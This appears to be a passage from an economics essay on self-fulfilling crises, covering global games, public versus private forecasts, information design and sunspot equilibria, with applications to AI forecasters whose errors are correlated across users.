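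Several thresholds can each be self-fulfilling even when everyone has private signals. In Lukyanov and Yosifov's main example, attacking costs 0.919, so the ordinary threshold is about 0.08. They used a computer-assisted proof to show that there are exactly three equilibria in which traders follow a cutoff. Without a defence, the currency would collapse if its strength were below about 0.004, 0.044 or 0.081, depending on the equilibrium. These thresholds are close together, and the example assumes large signal errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 for traders. Multiple thresholds also require an intermediate cost of defending. If defending costs more than about 0.93, the defender never acts and only one threshold remains.

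Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, studies players who can watch one another prepare. Two hunters each prepare to hunt either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare. They then inspect each other's equipment from a distance, and either can call off the hunt and start again after a delay. Occasionally a player prepares for the stag by mistake. If inspection is accurate enough and delay reduces the players' payoffs little enough, each does best to prepare for the stag every time and wait until the other appears to have done the same. Kuhle proves that both then hunt the stag with a probability close to one, even when hunting hares is risk dominant.

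Waiting may be worthwhile only if the delay reduces the payoff very little. Suppose two players get 5 each if both hunt the stag and 3 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. When the other player prepares for the stag by mistake 1 per cent of the time, waiting for that mistake is worthwhile only if each restart reduces the payoff by less than about 0.7 per cent, even with perfect inspection.

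The result also depends on each player being able to stop the hunt. Kuhle shows that if either player can force it to go ahead at no cost, both outcomes become possible again. This limits what scouting could do for a bank, because depositors who see a queue forming outside can't stop the people in it from withdrawing their money.

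## Why an accurate public forecast brings several outcomes back

When everyone's information about θ is private, the regime-change game has a single threshold, 1 − c, so the forecaster has only one correct announcement. But a widely read announcement gives people shared information, and each reader knows that the others have it. If the announcement is accurate enough, several outcomes become self-fulfilling again.

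### A forecast that everyone reads

Angeletos and Werning set out the standard model in *Crises and Prices* (2006). Each person sees a private signal x, which is θ plus an error with standard deviation σx. Everyone also sees the same public signal z, which is θ plus an error with standard deviation σz. We can think of z as the forecaster's published estimate of θ, the strength of the bank or currency, and not as a probability of collapse. Both errors are normally distributed, and people know nothing else about θ.

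Suppose people attack if their private signal is below some cutoff x*, which may depend on z. The share attacking is then Φ((x* − θ)/σx), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. This share falls as θ rises, so there is a threshold θ* at which the attack is only just large enough:

Φ((x* − θ*)/σx) = θ*.

A person whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent between attacking and staying out. This person averages x* and z, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by the squared error. They are indifferent if the resulting probability that θ is below θ* equals the cost c. Combining the two conditions gives a single equation:

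Φ⁻¹(θ*) = (σx/σz²)(θ* − z) + √(1 + σx²/σz²) Φ⁻¹(1 − c),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Every θ* that solves it is self-fulfilling: if people expect the status quo to fall whenever θ is below θ*, they attack in numbers that make this true.

The right-hand side is a straight line in θ* with slope σx/σz². The left-hand side is a curve that climbs from minus infinity at 0 to plus infinity at 1. The curve is least steep in the middle, where its slope is √(2π), or about 2.51. A line no steeper than that crosses the curve exactly once, wherever it lies. A steeper line crosses it three times for some values of z. The threshold is therefore unique for every possible forecast if and only if

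σx ≤ σz²√(2π).

Suppose private errors are 0.05, attacking costs 0.5, and the forecaster announces that θ is about 0.5.

| Forecast's error, σz | Slope of the line | Self-fulfilling thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993 |

With the less accurate forecast, only one threshold is possible, and someone who has read only the forecast should give collapse an even chance. With the more accurate one, θ is almost certainly between 0.2 and 0.8. The currency is then practically certain to survive if people expect the lowest threshold and practically certain to fall if they expect the highest. (The middle threshold is unstable, like the forecast of 0.8 in the startup example.) Greater accuracy makes the outcome less determinate once the forecast's error drops below about 0.14.

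The more accurate forecast is still only half as accurate as each reader's own signal, but it matters so much because it stops the reasoning that worked inwards from the extremes. A private signal of 1.1, for example, suggests a currency that could survive even if everybody attacked. A reader with that signal gives it four times the weight of the forecast, so their best estimate of θ is 0.98. If they expect the currency to fall at any strength below 0.993, they attack too. The rounds of elimination now stop at 0.007 and 0.993 instead of meeting in the middle.

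If the forecast is good or bad enough, there is still only one threshold. In this example, there are three thresholds only if the forecaster announces a number between about 0.355 and 0.645. At 0.7, the only threshold is close to zero, so the currency almost certainly survives.

### How fast each error must shrink

The earlier argument for a single outcome relied on very accurate private signals. It still works if the forecast's error stays fixed, because people stop using the forecast as private errors shrink towards zero, and the threshold returns to 1 − c. But public information may improve at the same time.

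Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, showed that as both kinds of signal become more precise, the equilibria approach those of the game with common knowledge if the public signal's variance (the squared error) shrinks at more than half the rate of the private signal's variance. This is why σz is squared in the uniqueness condition and σx is not.

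Private errors of 0.05 and a forecast error of 0.2 give a slope of 1.25. If both errors halve, the slope becomes 2.5, just below the limit of 2.51. If they halve again, it becomes 5 and three thresholds are possible. To keep the slope at 1.25, private errors would have to fall to a quarter of their size each time the forecast error halved. With private errors of 0.001, the forecast error has to be at least about 20 times as large as the private errors to guarantee a single threshold.

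Hellwig also explains the condition in terms of common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that everyone else does, and so on. The condition also determines whether common p-belief approaches common knowledge as the errors shrink. In an earlier version, *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium* (2000), Hellwig concluded that Morris and Shin's criticism of multiple equilibria is not robust if people have some valuable public information.

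### Forecasts made from the readers' own information

Public information often comes from private information. In 2001, before Argentina defaulted and devalued the peso, people closely watched bank deposits and the price of pesos for future delivery, both of which reflected what thousands of others already knew or feared.

Angeletos and Werning model this by letting people trade an asset before they decide whether to attack. The asset's payout depends on θ, so people with encouraging signals buy it and its price reveals something about θ. Random changes in supply prevent the price from revealing θ completely. People with more accurate signals trade more boldly, so the price follows θ more closely. Its error as a public signal is

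σz = γσεσx²,

where γ measures traders' dislike of risk and σε the randomness of supply. Halving private errors therefore cuts the price's error to a quarter. Suppose γσε is 10. With private errors of 0.2, the price has an error of 0.4 and there is one threshold. With private errors of 0.1, its error is also 0.1, and the slope of the line jumps from 1.25 to 10. Angeletos and Werning (2004), in a working version of *Crises and Prices*, describe a race between private information, which makes other people harder to predict, and public information, which makes them easier to predict. In this market, public information wins whenever either source of noise is small enough.

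Their simplest example is a talk show. The host picks N people at random, and they broadcast their signals to everyone else. The average of those signals has an error of σx/√N, so there is a unique threshold for every broadcast only if σx is at least N/√(2π). Even with one guest, that minimum is about 0.4, which is a large private error when the whole critical range has a width of 1.

An AI system that learns from its users' data may resemble this talk show. This is an inference, since Angeletos and Werning do not discuss AI, and it assumes that each user's data contain a separate clue about θ and that the system gives everyone the same estimate. If 100 users have clues with errors of 1, the average has an error of 0.1. The published average is then easily accurate enough to allow several outcomes, even though each user knows very little. Better user data would make it even more accurate.

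The system may also have an error of its own that better data do not remove. If an error of 0.1 always remains, a single threshold returns once the users' own errors fall below about 0.025. Similarly, Angeletos and Werning find that when the asset's payout contains extra noise that traders cannot predict, multiple outcomes occur over a middle range of private errors and disappear when those errors become very small.

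The extra noise does not have this effect if the asset pays less when the attack is larger, as company shares may in an economic crisis. A high price then discourages attacks, which raises the payout and justifies the high price. Several prices can therefore be self-fulfilling, and if a forecaster based its estimate on the price, the market would determine which one occurred. Even without a market, several outcomes are possible if depositors see a sufficiently accurate public signal of how many people are withdrawing.

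### When one threshold still leaves the outcome in doubt

Even with a unique threshold, the outcome can be hard to predict, because the threshold moves with the forecast. Suppose a currency has a true strength of 0.6, attacking costs 0.5 and private errors are 0.05. If nobody publishes a forecast, the threshold is 0.5 and the currency always survives. If a forecaster with an error of 0.2 announces 0.4, the threshold rises to about 0.6, which puts the currency at risk, and if the announcement is any lower, the currency collapses.

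| Forecast's error, σz | Chance that a currency with θ = 0.6 falls |
|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% |
| 0.4 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.15 | 22% |

The threshold is unique in every row. A more accurate forecaster makes smaller mistakes, but people rely on it more, and here the second effect is larger. Someone who knew θ and c exactly would still need to know the forecaster's mistake to predict whether this currency would fall.

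In the market model, more accurate private information can likewise make the outcome depend more on random changes in supply, even when there is only one equilibrium. Angeletos and Werning regard multiple equilibria as the extreme case of this sensitivity. A forecaster's error determines the outcome when there is only one threshold, but when there are several, something else must also determine which threshold applies.

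### The weight people give to public information

Readers who care about one another's behaviour have good reason to give a public forecast more weight than its accuracy deserves. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show this in a model that always has exactly one equilibrium. Each person chooses a number and loses by being far from θ or far from what others choose. The weight on matching others is r, and the weight on matching θ is 1 − r. If the public signal z has precision α and private signals have precision β, the equilibrium choice is

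(αz + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β).

With α = β, an isolated person would give each signal half the weight. With r = 0.75, people reasonably give the public signal 80 per cent of the weight, because it is the better guide to what others will choose. But an error in the public signal affects everyone's choice, whereas errors in private signals differ from person to person.

Morris and Shin measure the harm by how far people's choices are from θ. If r is still 0.75 and the average squared distance is 1 without a public signal, adding one that is one eighth as precise as a private signal raises it to 1.33, so a weak public forecast can be worse than none. The distance returns to 1 when the public signal is half as precise as a private one, and falls to 0.68 when the two are equally precise.

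Svensson (2006) argued in *Social Value of Public Information* that this result mostly supports openness by central banks, though many readers had taken it as an argument against openness. Making the public signal more precise reduces welfare only if people care more about matching others than about matching θ and the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as a private one, so its typical error would have to be nearly three times as large. Central banks spend far more on economic data than any individual does, and Svensson cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts beat private ones. If the two kinds of signal are equally precise, publishing is always better than not publishing.

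Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in their reply, also called *Social Value of Public Information*. Svensson's argument concerns a game with one equilibrium, in which a very accurate forecast brings everyone close to θ. In such a game, the argument would probably also apply to an AI forecaster that is more accurate than its individual readers. His reassurance does not apply to the regime-change game, because a very accurate forecast there can make both collapse and survival self-fulfilling.

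Morris and colleagues also gave an example in which public and private signals share a mistake, such as a flawed conventional wisdom. A central bank has two estimates of θ, one containing the shared mistake and the other a separate error of the same size. The average of the two is twice as precise as the second estimate alone. With r = 0.5, however, the average squared distance from θ is 0.39 if the bank publishes the average and 0.35 if it publishes only the second estimate. The more accurate forecast does more harm because it repeats a mistake already in people's own signals.

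Svensson answered that, in this example, a bank that averaged many people's signals would pick up only half of the shared mistake. Publishing its best estimate then reduces the distance to 0.20. But in that equilibrium, people ignore their own signals completely and follow the forecast, so an AI system that learned from their later behaviour would discover nothing new about θ. Morris and colleagues have the same worry about a central bank, which looks to markets for guidance but may see "merely its own reflection" after shaping what the markets believe.

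### Private questions to the same model

A forecaster can influence everyone in the same way without publishing anything. If millions of people separately ask one AI model about their bank, the answers may look like private information, but their errors will be correlated.

Using different companies' models may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) collected probabilities from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who correctly give an event a 50 per cent chance will have the same error whether or not it happens. The models are also old now. Spiro found no clear sign that their errors had spread to the site's human forecasters after ChatGPT appeared, but the test had only about a 23 per cent chance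 of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The human forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

People may also leave the decision to an AI agent. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter or a city. When rewarded for matching a partner, two copies of the same model agreed 72 per cent of the time, and two people agreed 31 per cent of the time. When rewarded for differing, the copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time, and people 4 per cent. Copies of one model might therefore all run, or all stay, without an announcement to coordinate them.

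The effect of a shared error depends on what people can infer about one another's answers. Suppose people know only the model's answer, its error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and attacking costs 0.5. If all users receive exactly the same answer and know this, both outcomes are self-fulfilling for any answer between 0 and 1. If random variation makes their answers differ very slightly, a person whose answer is at the cutoff again thinks every share of attackers is equally likely, so there is a single cutoff, at 0.5. A currency with a strength of 0.6 still falls about 16 per cent of the time, because the shared error sometimes pushes nearly everyone's answer below the cutoff.

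Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) show in *Similarity of Information in Games* that more closely correlated information can make the largest possible run smaller. In their example, two depositors each decide whether to stay or run. The payoffs are those of Carlsson and van Damme's game, with staying in place of investing and running in place of not investing. Each depositor receives a good, middling or bad report, and always stays after a good report and runs after a bad one.

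Suppose a middling report means that θ is 0.5, so a depositor who receives one gains 0.5 by staying if the other depositor stays, but loses 0.5 by staying if the other runs. In the largest possible run, everyone without a good report runs. If a depositor with a middling report thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the other has a good one, running is the better choice, so this run is an equilibrium.

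Replacing some pairs of one good and one bad report with pairs in which one is middling makes the reports more correlated. With suitable numbers, the correlation when θ is 0.5 rises from 0.11 to 0.25, while each kind of report remains as common as before. But a reader of a middling report now thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the other reader has a good one, and so stays, which means the larger run is no longer an equilibrium.

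Correlation is therefore the wrong measure here. In the example, it rises even though the chance that a depositor with a middling report faces another with the same report falls from 35 to 15 per cent. Basak and colleagues propose a measure under which information becomes more similar only if the change makes people with any given report think it more likely that others received the same report and less likely that they received any different one. In a broad class of coordination games, making information more similar in this sense preserves every existing symmetric equilibrium and may add others, so the largest possible run can grow and the smallest can shrink. A regulator who expects the worst equilibrium should want less similar information, and one who expects the best should want more.

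When many people ask the same model and realize that others are asking it too, similarity in this stricter sense probably increases. Each person becomes more confident that others have received the same answer. Unlike with a new public forecast, this can happen without anyone becoming better informed about the bank.

Whether that agreement helps also depends on whether the answer is right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, compared the trading decisions of seven language models in 64 scenarios, after removing the part of each decision that a gap between price and true value could explain. Decisions were more closely correlated between more capable models. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the variance in a single model's decisions.

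Ross and colleagues then put language models into simulated markets. When the models had accurate information about an asset's value, prices followed that value more closely as the models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In another version, every model also read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Prices then moved further from the true value as the number of models increased, and with only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

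## Adding noise to the forecast or giving each reader a different one

If an accurate public forecast allows several outcomes, the forecaster could publish a less accurate forecast. When readers' private errors are 0.05, Angeletos and Werning's model has a single threshold only if the published estimate of θ has an error of at least √(0.05/√(2π)), or about 0.14. A forecaster with a more accurate estimate can add random noise until the published error is that large.

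### The cost of the noise

The squares of independent errors add up, so a forecaster whose own error is 0.1 has to add noise of about 0.1 to reach 0.14, which doubles the average squared error. Readers who combine the forecast with good information of their own lose little accuracy, as their final error rises only from 0.045 to 0.047. Badly informed readers lose much more. If private errors are 0.2, the forecast needs an error of at least 0.28, and a reader's final error rises from 0.09 to 0.16. This method therefore requires the most noise when people most need the forecast.

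The noise also determines some outcomes. In the earlier example, a currency with a strength of 0.6 always survived if nobody published a forecast. With a published error of 0.14, it falls about 24 per cent of the time.

A forecaster rewarded for low squared error would also leave the noise out, so someone has to require it.

### Averaging the noise away

Suppose the forecaster knows θ exactly and publishes a new estimate every morning, each with fresh noise of 0.2. After two mornings, the average of the published estimates has an error of 0.2/√2, or about 0.14, which is still just large enough to guarantee a single threshold. The error falls to 0.12 after the third morning and 0.1 after the fourth. These errors are too small to guarantee a single threshold, so several outcomes are possible again, even though each announcement contained the prescribed noise.

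The forecaster could draw the noise once and reuse it for as long as θ stays the same, but it would also have to recognize every question that depends on θ. "Will the bank fail?", "How large are its losses?" and "Will it need a rescue?" all do. If each answer has its own noise, a newspaper that prints all of them can average much of it away. (Averaging removes only noise that the forecaster adds. If the forecaster is mistaken about θ, asking again produces the same mistake.) A leak removes the protection even faster, because once the press publishes the forecaster's internal estimate, the noise in the official one no longer matters.

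Private questions are safer until people post their answers. If each person asks four times and gets fresh noise each time, their averages differ, so nobody knows exactly what the others have learned. But if readers know nothing about θ except a personal answer with an error of 0.2, one widely shared screenshot is accurate enough to make several self-fulfilling outcomes possible again.

The forecaster must also publish whatever number it draws, even when that number will do harm. In the currency example with published noise of 0.2, a draw of 0.35 would bring down a currency whose strength the forecaster knows to be 0.6, so it would be tempted to draw again. If readers suspect that it discards unwelcome numbers, they can no longer assume that an announcement has the stated error, and the calculation that produced a single threshold no longer applies.

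### Public tests judged by their worst outcome

Random noise is a crude way to withhold information, and economists have looked for better ways under the name of information design. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) defines an information designer as someone who commits to a rule for informing players but can't force them to act or change the consequences of their actions. When several equilibria are possible, a cautious designer judges each rule by its worst equilibrium. Telling depositors to keep their money in the bank would fail this standard because they could all ignore the advice and withdraw it, so the rule has to make staying the only reasonable choice.

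*Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (Goldstein and Huang, 2016) studies a policy maker who promises to abandon the status quo whenever θ is below some cutoff. Everyone sees whether this has happened. If it hasn't, every trader, whatever their private signal, learns that θ is above the cutoff and is less inclined to attack. The policy maker looks for the lowest cutoff at which nobody attacks after learning this.

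The gain can be small when traders are already well informed. With c = 0.3 and private errors of up to 0.05, the status quo would fall whenever θ is below 0.7 if nobody announced anything. The marginal trader has a signal of 0.72 and thinks θ could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.77, with a 30 per cent chance that it is below 0.7. This trader learns nothing from an announcement that θ is above 0.66. Announcing that θ is above a cutoff just over 0.67 rules out some of the cases in which an attack would succeed, and that is enough to stop every attack. Announcing whether θ is above this cutoff therefore saves currencies with θ between about 0.67 and 0.7, and those below the cutoff would have fallen anyway.

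Galvão and Shalders (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Crises and Central Bank Communication*, model a central bank that announces which of several intervals θ is in, and find that it never needs more than two intervals. The upper interval has to be wide enough to include both currencies that an attack could break and ones that nobody would profit from attacking. If the bank announced a separate middle interval, everyone would know that a joint attack could be profitable, and both attacking and staying out could become self-fulfilling. The bank can be as precise as it likes about currencies that are going to fall.

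This result depends on the bank committing to a disclosure rule before it sees θ. If it decides what to say afterward, traders can assume the worst whenever it is vague. The bank then has to reveal when the currency is strong, so vagueness at other times exposes a weaker currency. In the worst equilibrium, traders attack whenever a joint attack would be profitable.

*Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) allows any public disclosure rule and applies its model to bank stress tests, in which a regulator examines whether banks could survive bad conditions. Investors with different private information decide whether to keep funding a bank. Inostroza and Pavan prove that the regulator loses nothing by getting all investors to do the same thing. To any disclosure rule, the regulator can add an announcement of whether the bank would survive in the worst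 equilibrium under that rule. Investors who hear that it would survive can rule out every case in which investing would have lost them money. They all become more willing to invest, and they know the others have too. The bank fails in the same cases as before, no investor is worse off, and some are better off because they no longer make the wrong choice.

But investors should not all come to agree about how strong the bank is. An investor who stays must not be able to tell whether the others stay because they know the bank is safe or because they are relying on each other. If everyone knew that the bank was weak enough for a run to destroy it, a run would again be self-fulfilling.

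A plain pass or fail is enough if no announcement can change which investors are more optimistic. Otherwise, extra detail may help. In one of Inostroza and Pavan's examples, no pass/fail test can save every bank capable of surviving, but a test can if it also reveals whether a passing bank's strength is close to 1.

The best test may also pass some banks that are weaker than ones it fails. When investors' private errors are small and bounded, the regulator can pass a thin band of weaker banks in exchange for failing an even thinner band just above the old cutoff. The investors whose decisions matter most at the cutoff already know that the bank isn't in the lower band, so passing that band doesn't alarm them. Inostroza and Pavan find that such tests can reduce the total chance of failure if the regulator cares equally about saving every bank. A regulator who puts enough extra weight on saving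 strong banks would use a single cutoff, which would also be easier to defend in public.

### Private messages to two depositors

A forecaster that answers people separately can do something a public test can't. Suppose that each of 100 banks has two depositors. Forty of the banks are strong and survive whatever the depositors do. The other 60 are weak and survive only if both depositors stay. Staying rather than running gains a depositor 1 if the bank survives and loses 1 if it fails. A depositor who expects the other to run will therefore stay only if the bank is more likely than not to be strong.

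If the forecaster announces nothing, a bank has a 40 per cent chance of being strong, and it is an equilibrium for both of its depositors to run. Out of 100 banks, the forecaster could publicly give a "pass" to the 40 strong ones and slightly fewer than 40 of the weak ones. In the worst equilibrium, the remaining weak banks, just over 20, would still suffer a run.

Now suppose the forecaster sends each depositor a private message, either 1 or 2. If the bank is strong, both receive 1. If it is weak, a coin toss decides which depositor receives 1, and the other receives 2. Both depositors know this rule.

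A depositor receives message 1 in 70 cases out of 100, and the bank is strong in 40 of those 70. The 57 per cent chance that the bank is strong is enough for this depositor to stay, even if the other is certain to run at a weak bank. A depositor who receives message 2 knows that the bank is weak, but also knows that the other depositor received message 1 and will stay, so staying is the better choice here too. Both depositors therefore stay in all 100 cases, and "run" is no longer a self-fulfilling forecast for any of the banks.

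If only 20 banks in 100 were strong, a similar chain of four messages would be enough. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, in *On Information Design in Games*, worked out the best information for a related two-player investment game.

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) call the general principle sequential obedience in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*. The designer must be able to put the players in some order, perhaps a random one, so that each is willing to stay even if only those earlier in the order do. In the example, the depositor who receives message 1 goes first. Strong banks make going first worthwhile, and once the first depositor stays, it is worthwhile for the other to stay too.

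### Private messages to a crowd

Li, Song and Zhao (2022), in *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, found the best private messages for defending the status quo in the regime-change game, assuming that people have no other information. If attacking costs 0.3 and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.2, their rule works as follows.

If θ is above 1, everyone receives message A. If θ is between 0.59 and 1, a share of just over 1 − θ receives A and the rest receive B. At a strength of θ = 0.8, for example, just over a fifth receive A. If θ is between 0.33 and 0.59, a share of just over 1 − θ receives B and the rest receive C, and the same pattern continues through the weaker bands. Each person receives either the message that matches the true band or the one for the next band up, which is why Li and colleagues call the method local obfuscation.

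Someone who receives A works out that the chance of θ being 1 or less is at most 30 per cent, so attacking isn't worthwhile even if everyone else attacks. Someone who receives B knows that the holders of A will stay out. If θ is between 0.59 and 1, too few people are left for an attack to succeed. An attack could work only if θ is in the next band down, and the chance of that is again at most 30 per cent. The same reasoning keeps the holders of C from attacking, and then everyone else down to a θ of about 0.24. Below that, everyone receives a message that reveals the weakness and attacks.

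The table compares this rule with simpler ones, using the same cost and range of θ.

| What the forecaster discloses | In the worst equilibrium, the status quo falls if θ is below about | Chance of falling |
|---|---|---|
| The exact value of θ, publicly | 1 | 83% |
| A public pass or fail | 0.91 | 76% |
| A separate, nearly exact estimate for each reader | 0.70 | 58% |
| Two private messages | 0.59 | 49% |
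| Three private messages | 0.33 | 27% |
| Unlimited private messages | 0.24 | 20% |

The third row is the ordinary global game, with errors that the forecaster supplies. Every reader gets an almost perfect estimate of θ, so this method can produce a single outcome without the large loss of accuracy that public noise requires. It can fail if the forecaster rounds its answers to two decimal places and the personal noise is much smaller than the rounding step. Nearly everyone then sees the same number and expects others to have seen it, so several outcomes are possible again.

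Private messages do better than a public test because they use strong cases more sparingly. Readers will tolerate a 30 per cent chance that the status quo is vulnerable. Under a public test, every reader has to see the "pass" for a currency with a strength of 0.8, and they all count against that limit. With private messages, only about a fifth of readers receive A. The difference is greatest when hardly any currencies are safe. As the top of the range of θ falls towards 1, the public cutoff rises to 1 and the test saves almost no currencies, while the cutoff for unlimited private messages rises only to 0.4.

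Two or three messages achieve most of this. Some people still attack a status quo that survives, because there is no further message to discourage them.

*Implementation via Information Design Using Global Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2022) reaches the same limit with a different construction. Everyone first learns from a public announcement whether θ is above the cutoff. If it is, each person also receives a slightly noisy private reading of a second number, which is designed to reveal only whether θ is near the very top of its range. People with the highest readings know that the status quo is safe and stay out, and the step-by-step reasoning of a global game then leads everyone else to stay out too.

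Most readers can't tell a weak currency that passed from a fairly strong one, so they respond to the average, and the weaker currencies benefit from being grouped with the stronger ones. The cutoff is the point at which the average strength of everything that passes, counting any strength above 1 as 1, equals 1 − c. In the example, currencies above 0.24 have an average strength of 0.7, which is the strength a single currency would need to survive if everyone had a nearly exact private estimate.

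### Keeping the readers apart

These schemes work only if people don't know what messages others received. In the two-depositor example, when the bank is weak, one depositor receives a 1 and the other a 2. If they compare messages, both learn that the bank is weak, and running together becomes an equilibrium again.

Li and colleagues give reasons why a crowd might be harder to inform. Only two messages circulate at a time, so two people who talk will often have received the same one. The messages also differ only slightly, and people talk mostly to others like themselves. A small group that discovers the truth can't attack successfully on its own unless the status quo is very weak.

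Comparing messages publicly threatens the scheme more than private talk does. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the share of people who receive the lower of the two messages is almost exactly θ, the strength of the currency. If the true strength were 0.8, a newspaper could therefore estimate it with a typical error of 0.04 by asking 100 readers which message they had received. Publishing the estimate would give all readers the information that the scheme was designed to scatter.

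Even imperfect knowledge of other people's messages can bring back several equilibria. In *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015), each of two players gets one signal about the situation and another about what the other player saw. The players then have to coordinate on how much weight to give each kind of signal. When the signals are accurate, there are several equilibria, even though all the information is still private.

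The effect of more communication can depend on how much there already is. In the model in *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, propaganda works best when information hardly spreads between citizens or spreads to almost everyone, and less well in between. A regime in that model may also do better by targeting people at the edges of the network than those at its centre.

### Whether this is steering

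A forecaster that uses any of these rules has decided that the status quo should survive, and has deliberately kept each reader from knowing what the others were told. This is a serious objection because people usually want a single predictable outcome so that the forecaster can't choose one, and under these rules the outcome is predictable because somebody chose it. With suitable assumptions, a designer who wanted the bank to fail could use the same mathematics.

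Li and colleagues' main practical illustration is a government that controls the internet and sends citizens slightly different accounts of its own strength. In the example with θ between 0 and 1.2, a regime that relies on public statements survives at every strength only if it raises the cost of attacking to at least 0.83, for instance by hiring more police. With private messages, a cost of about 0.42 is enough. The scheme is most useful to an autocrat at that cost, and also most credible, because the regime's disclosure rule already protects it in every case and it has no reason to break the rule. An earlier version of Inostroza and Pavan's work (2019) likewise attributes the benefit of telling investors different things to "dividing-and-conquering" the market.

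One reply is that a forecaster can't avoid influencing the outcome. Galvão and Shalders show that publishing everything it knows can lead to an attack whenever a joint attack would benefit the attackers. If it publishes nothing, the outcome depends on whatever else people know. This is a good argument against treating accuracy as neutral, but it doesn't show that the forecaster should be the one to choose the outcome.

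A second reply is that the readers in these models are not deceived. They know the rule, interpret their messages correctly and would make the same decision if they were told the whole scheme but not the other messages. Real readers may be less careful. If a currency has a strength of 0.8 and someone takes message A to mean that its strength is above 1, they believe something false. Li and colleagues describe some of the messages as "disinformation".

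Bank stress tests are the best evidence that people accept some disclosure of this kind. Regulators in the United States and the European Union test how banks would fare under adverse conditions and publish the results, partly to prevent runs. Inostroza and Pavan recommend combining a pass or fail grade with some further information, which they think is broadly consistent with common practice. Few people consider a regulator manipulative for hoping that a good result will calm depositors.

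A stress test, however, gives everybody the same result, and its purpose is public. People's acceptance of stress tests is a much better argument for public tests than for private messages, which Li and colleagues note may be unlawful in some settings. In the example, a public test reduces the chance of collapse only from 83 to 76 per cent. Most of the further reduction to 20 per cent comes from telling people different things, for which stress tests offer no precedent.

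A designer may be able to avoid this if people make their decisions over time. In *Informational Puts* (2024), the designer uses only public signals and releases extra information if people depart from the course it wants them to take. This information very probably makes them slightly more confident, but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. Because people know the designer will respond this way, they worry less about what others will do later, and only one outcome remains. The designer also has almost no incentive to abandon the policy partway through, so it needs much less power to commit to it in advance. The designer doesn't have to stop readers from sharing information, but it still chooses the course.

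## Random announcements and random withholding

A forecaster can use randomness and still give every reader the same exact number. It could pick one of the self-fulfilling forecasts at random and announce it, so that the choice doesn't depend on its reward or training history. Or it could randomly withhold some finished forecasts and be scored only on the withheld ones, which removes the reward for influencing events.

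### Drawing a forecast by lot

For the bank with 100 depositors, forecasts of 20 per cent and 100 per cent withdrawals are both self-fulfilling. Suppose the forecaster draws a ball from a bag of nine white balls and one black one, and announces "20 per cent" if it is white and "100 per cent" if it is black. Patient depositors who expect the others to act on the announcement do best to wait after hearing "20 per cent", because waiting then pays more than withdrawing, and to join the queue after hearing "100 per cent", because waiting then pays nothing. Whichever forecast is announced comes true, even though the draw has nothing to do with the bank.

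The ball is a sunspot. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, show that such an event can change prices even when everyone is rational and agrees on the odds. Their simplest case is an economy with two possible sets of equilibrium prices, in which nobody can insure against the event beforehand. If people expect the first set of prices after sunspots and the second set otherwise, those are the prices they get. (The name is a joke about the economist Jevons, who, according to Shell's *Sunspot Equilibrium* (2007), seriously tried to explain business cycles by real sunspots.)

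The draw is a simple case of a correlated equilibrium, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974 and restated in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). In the general version, each player learns only the action suggested to them. Not every lottery qualifies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, so no one would cooperate because of a coin toss.

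Private suggestions can give players a higher average payoff than a public draw. In one of Aumann's examples, a game of chicken, two drivers each decide whether to swerve. They get 6 each if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A public coin toss to decide who swerves gives each driver 4.5 on average. A device could instead pick, with equal chances, "both swerve", "only the first swerves" or "only the second swerves", and tell each driver only their own part. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving earns 4 on average and going straight earns 3.5. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so going straight earns 7 and swerving earns 6. Both follow the suggestions and average 5. A public forecast cannot produce this result, because everyone who hears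 it knows what the others have heard. They will follow it only if it describes an ordinary equilibrium.

Someone still has to set the odds of the draw. Even equal odds require a choice, because the forecaster must decide which forecasts to include. In the startup example, an equal draw among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 gives the founder a 60 per cent chance of success. If the forecaster leaves out 0.8 because it is unstable, her chance falls to 50 per cent.

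### Readers who ignore the draw

Depositors have good reason to follow the ball only if they expect others to follow it, so they could behave very differently with the same bag of balls.

| What patient depositors do | Chance of a run |
|---|---|
| Follow the announcement | 10% |
| Stay, whatever the announcement | 0% |
| Run, whatever the announcement | 100% |
| Do the opposite of the announcement | 90% |

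Each row is an equilibrium, because no single depositor gains by responding differently from the rest. In the last three rows, some or all of the announcements are false. Cass and Shell prove that their economy always has an equilibrium in which sunspots make no difference, so adding a lottery never rules out the outcomes that were possible without it.

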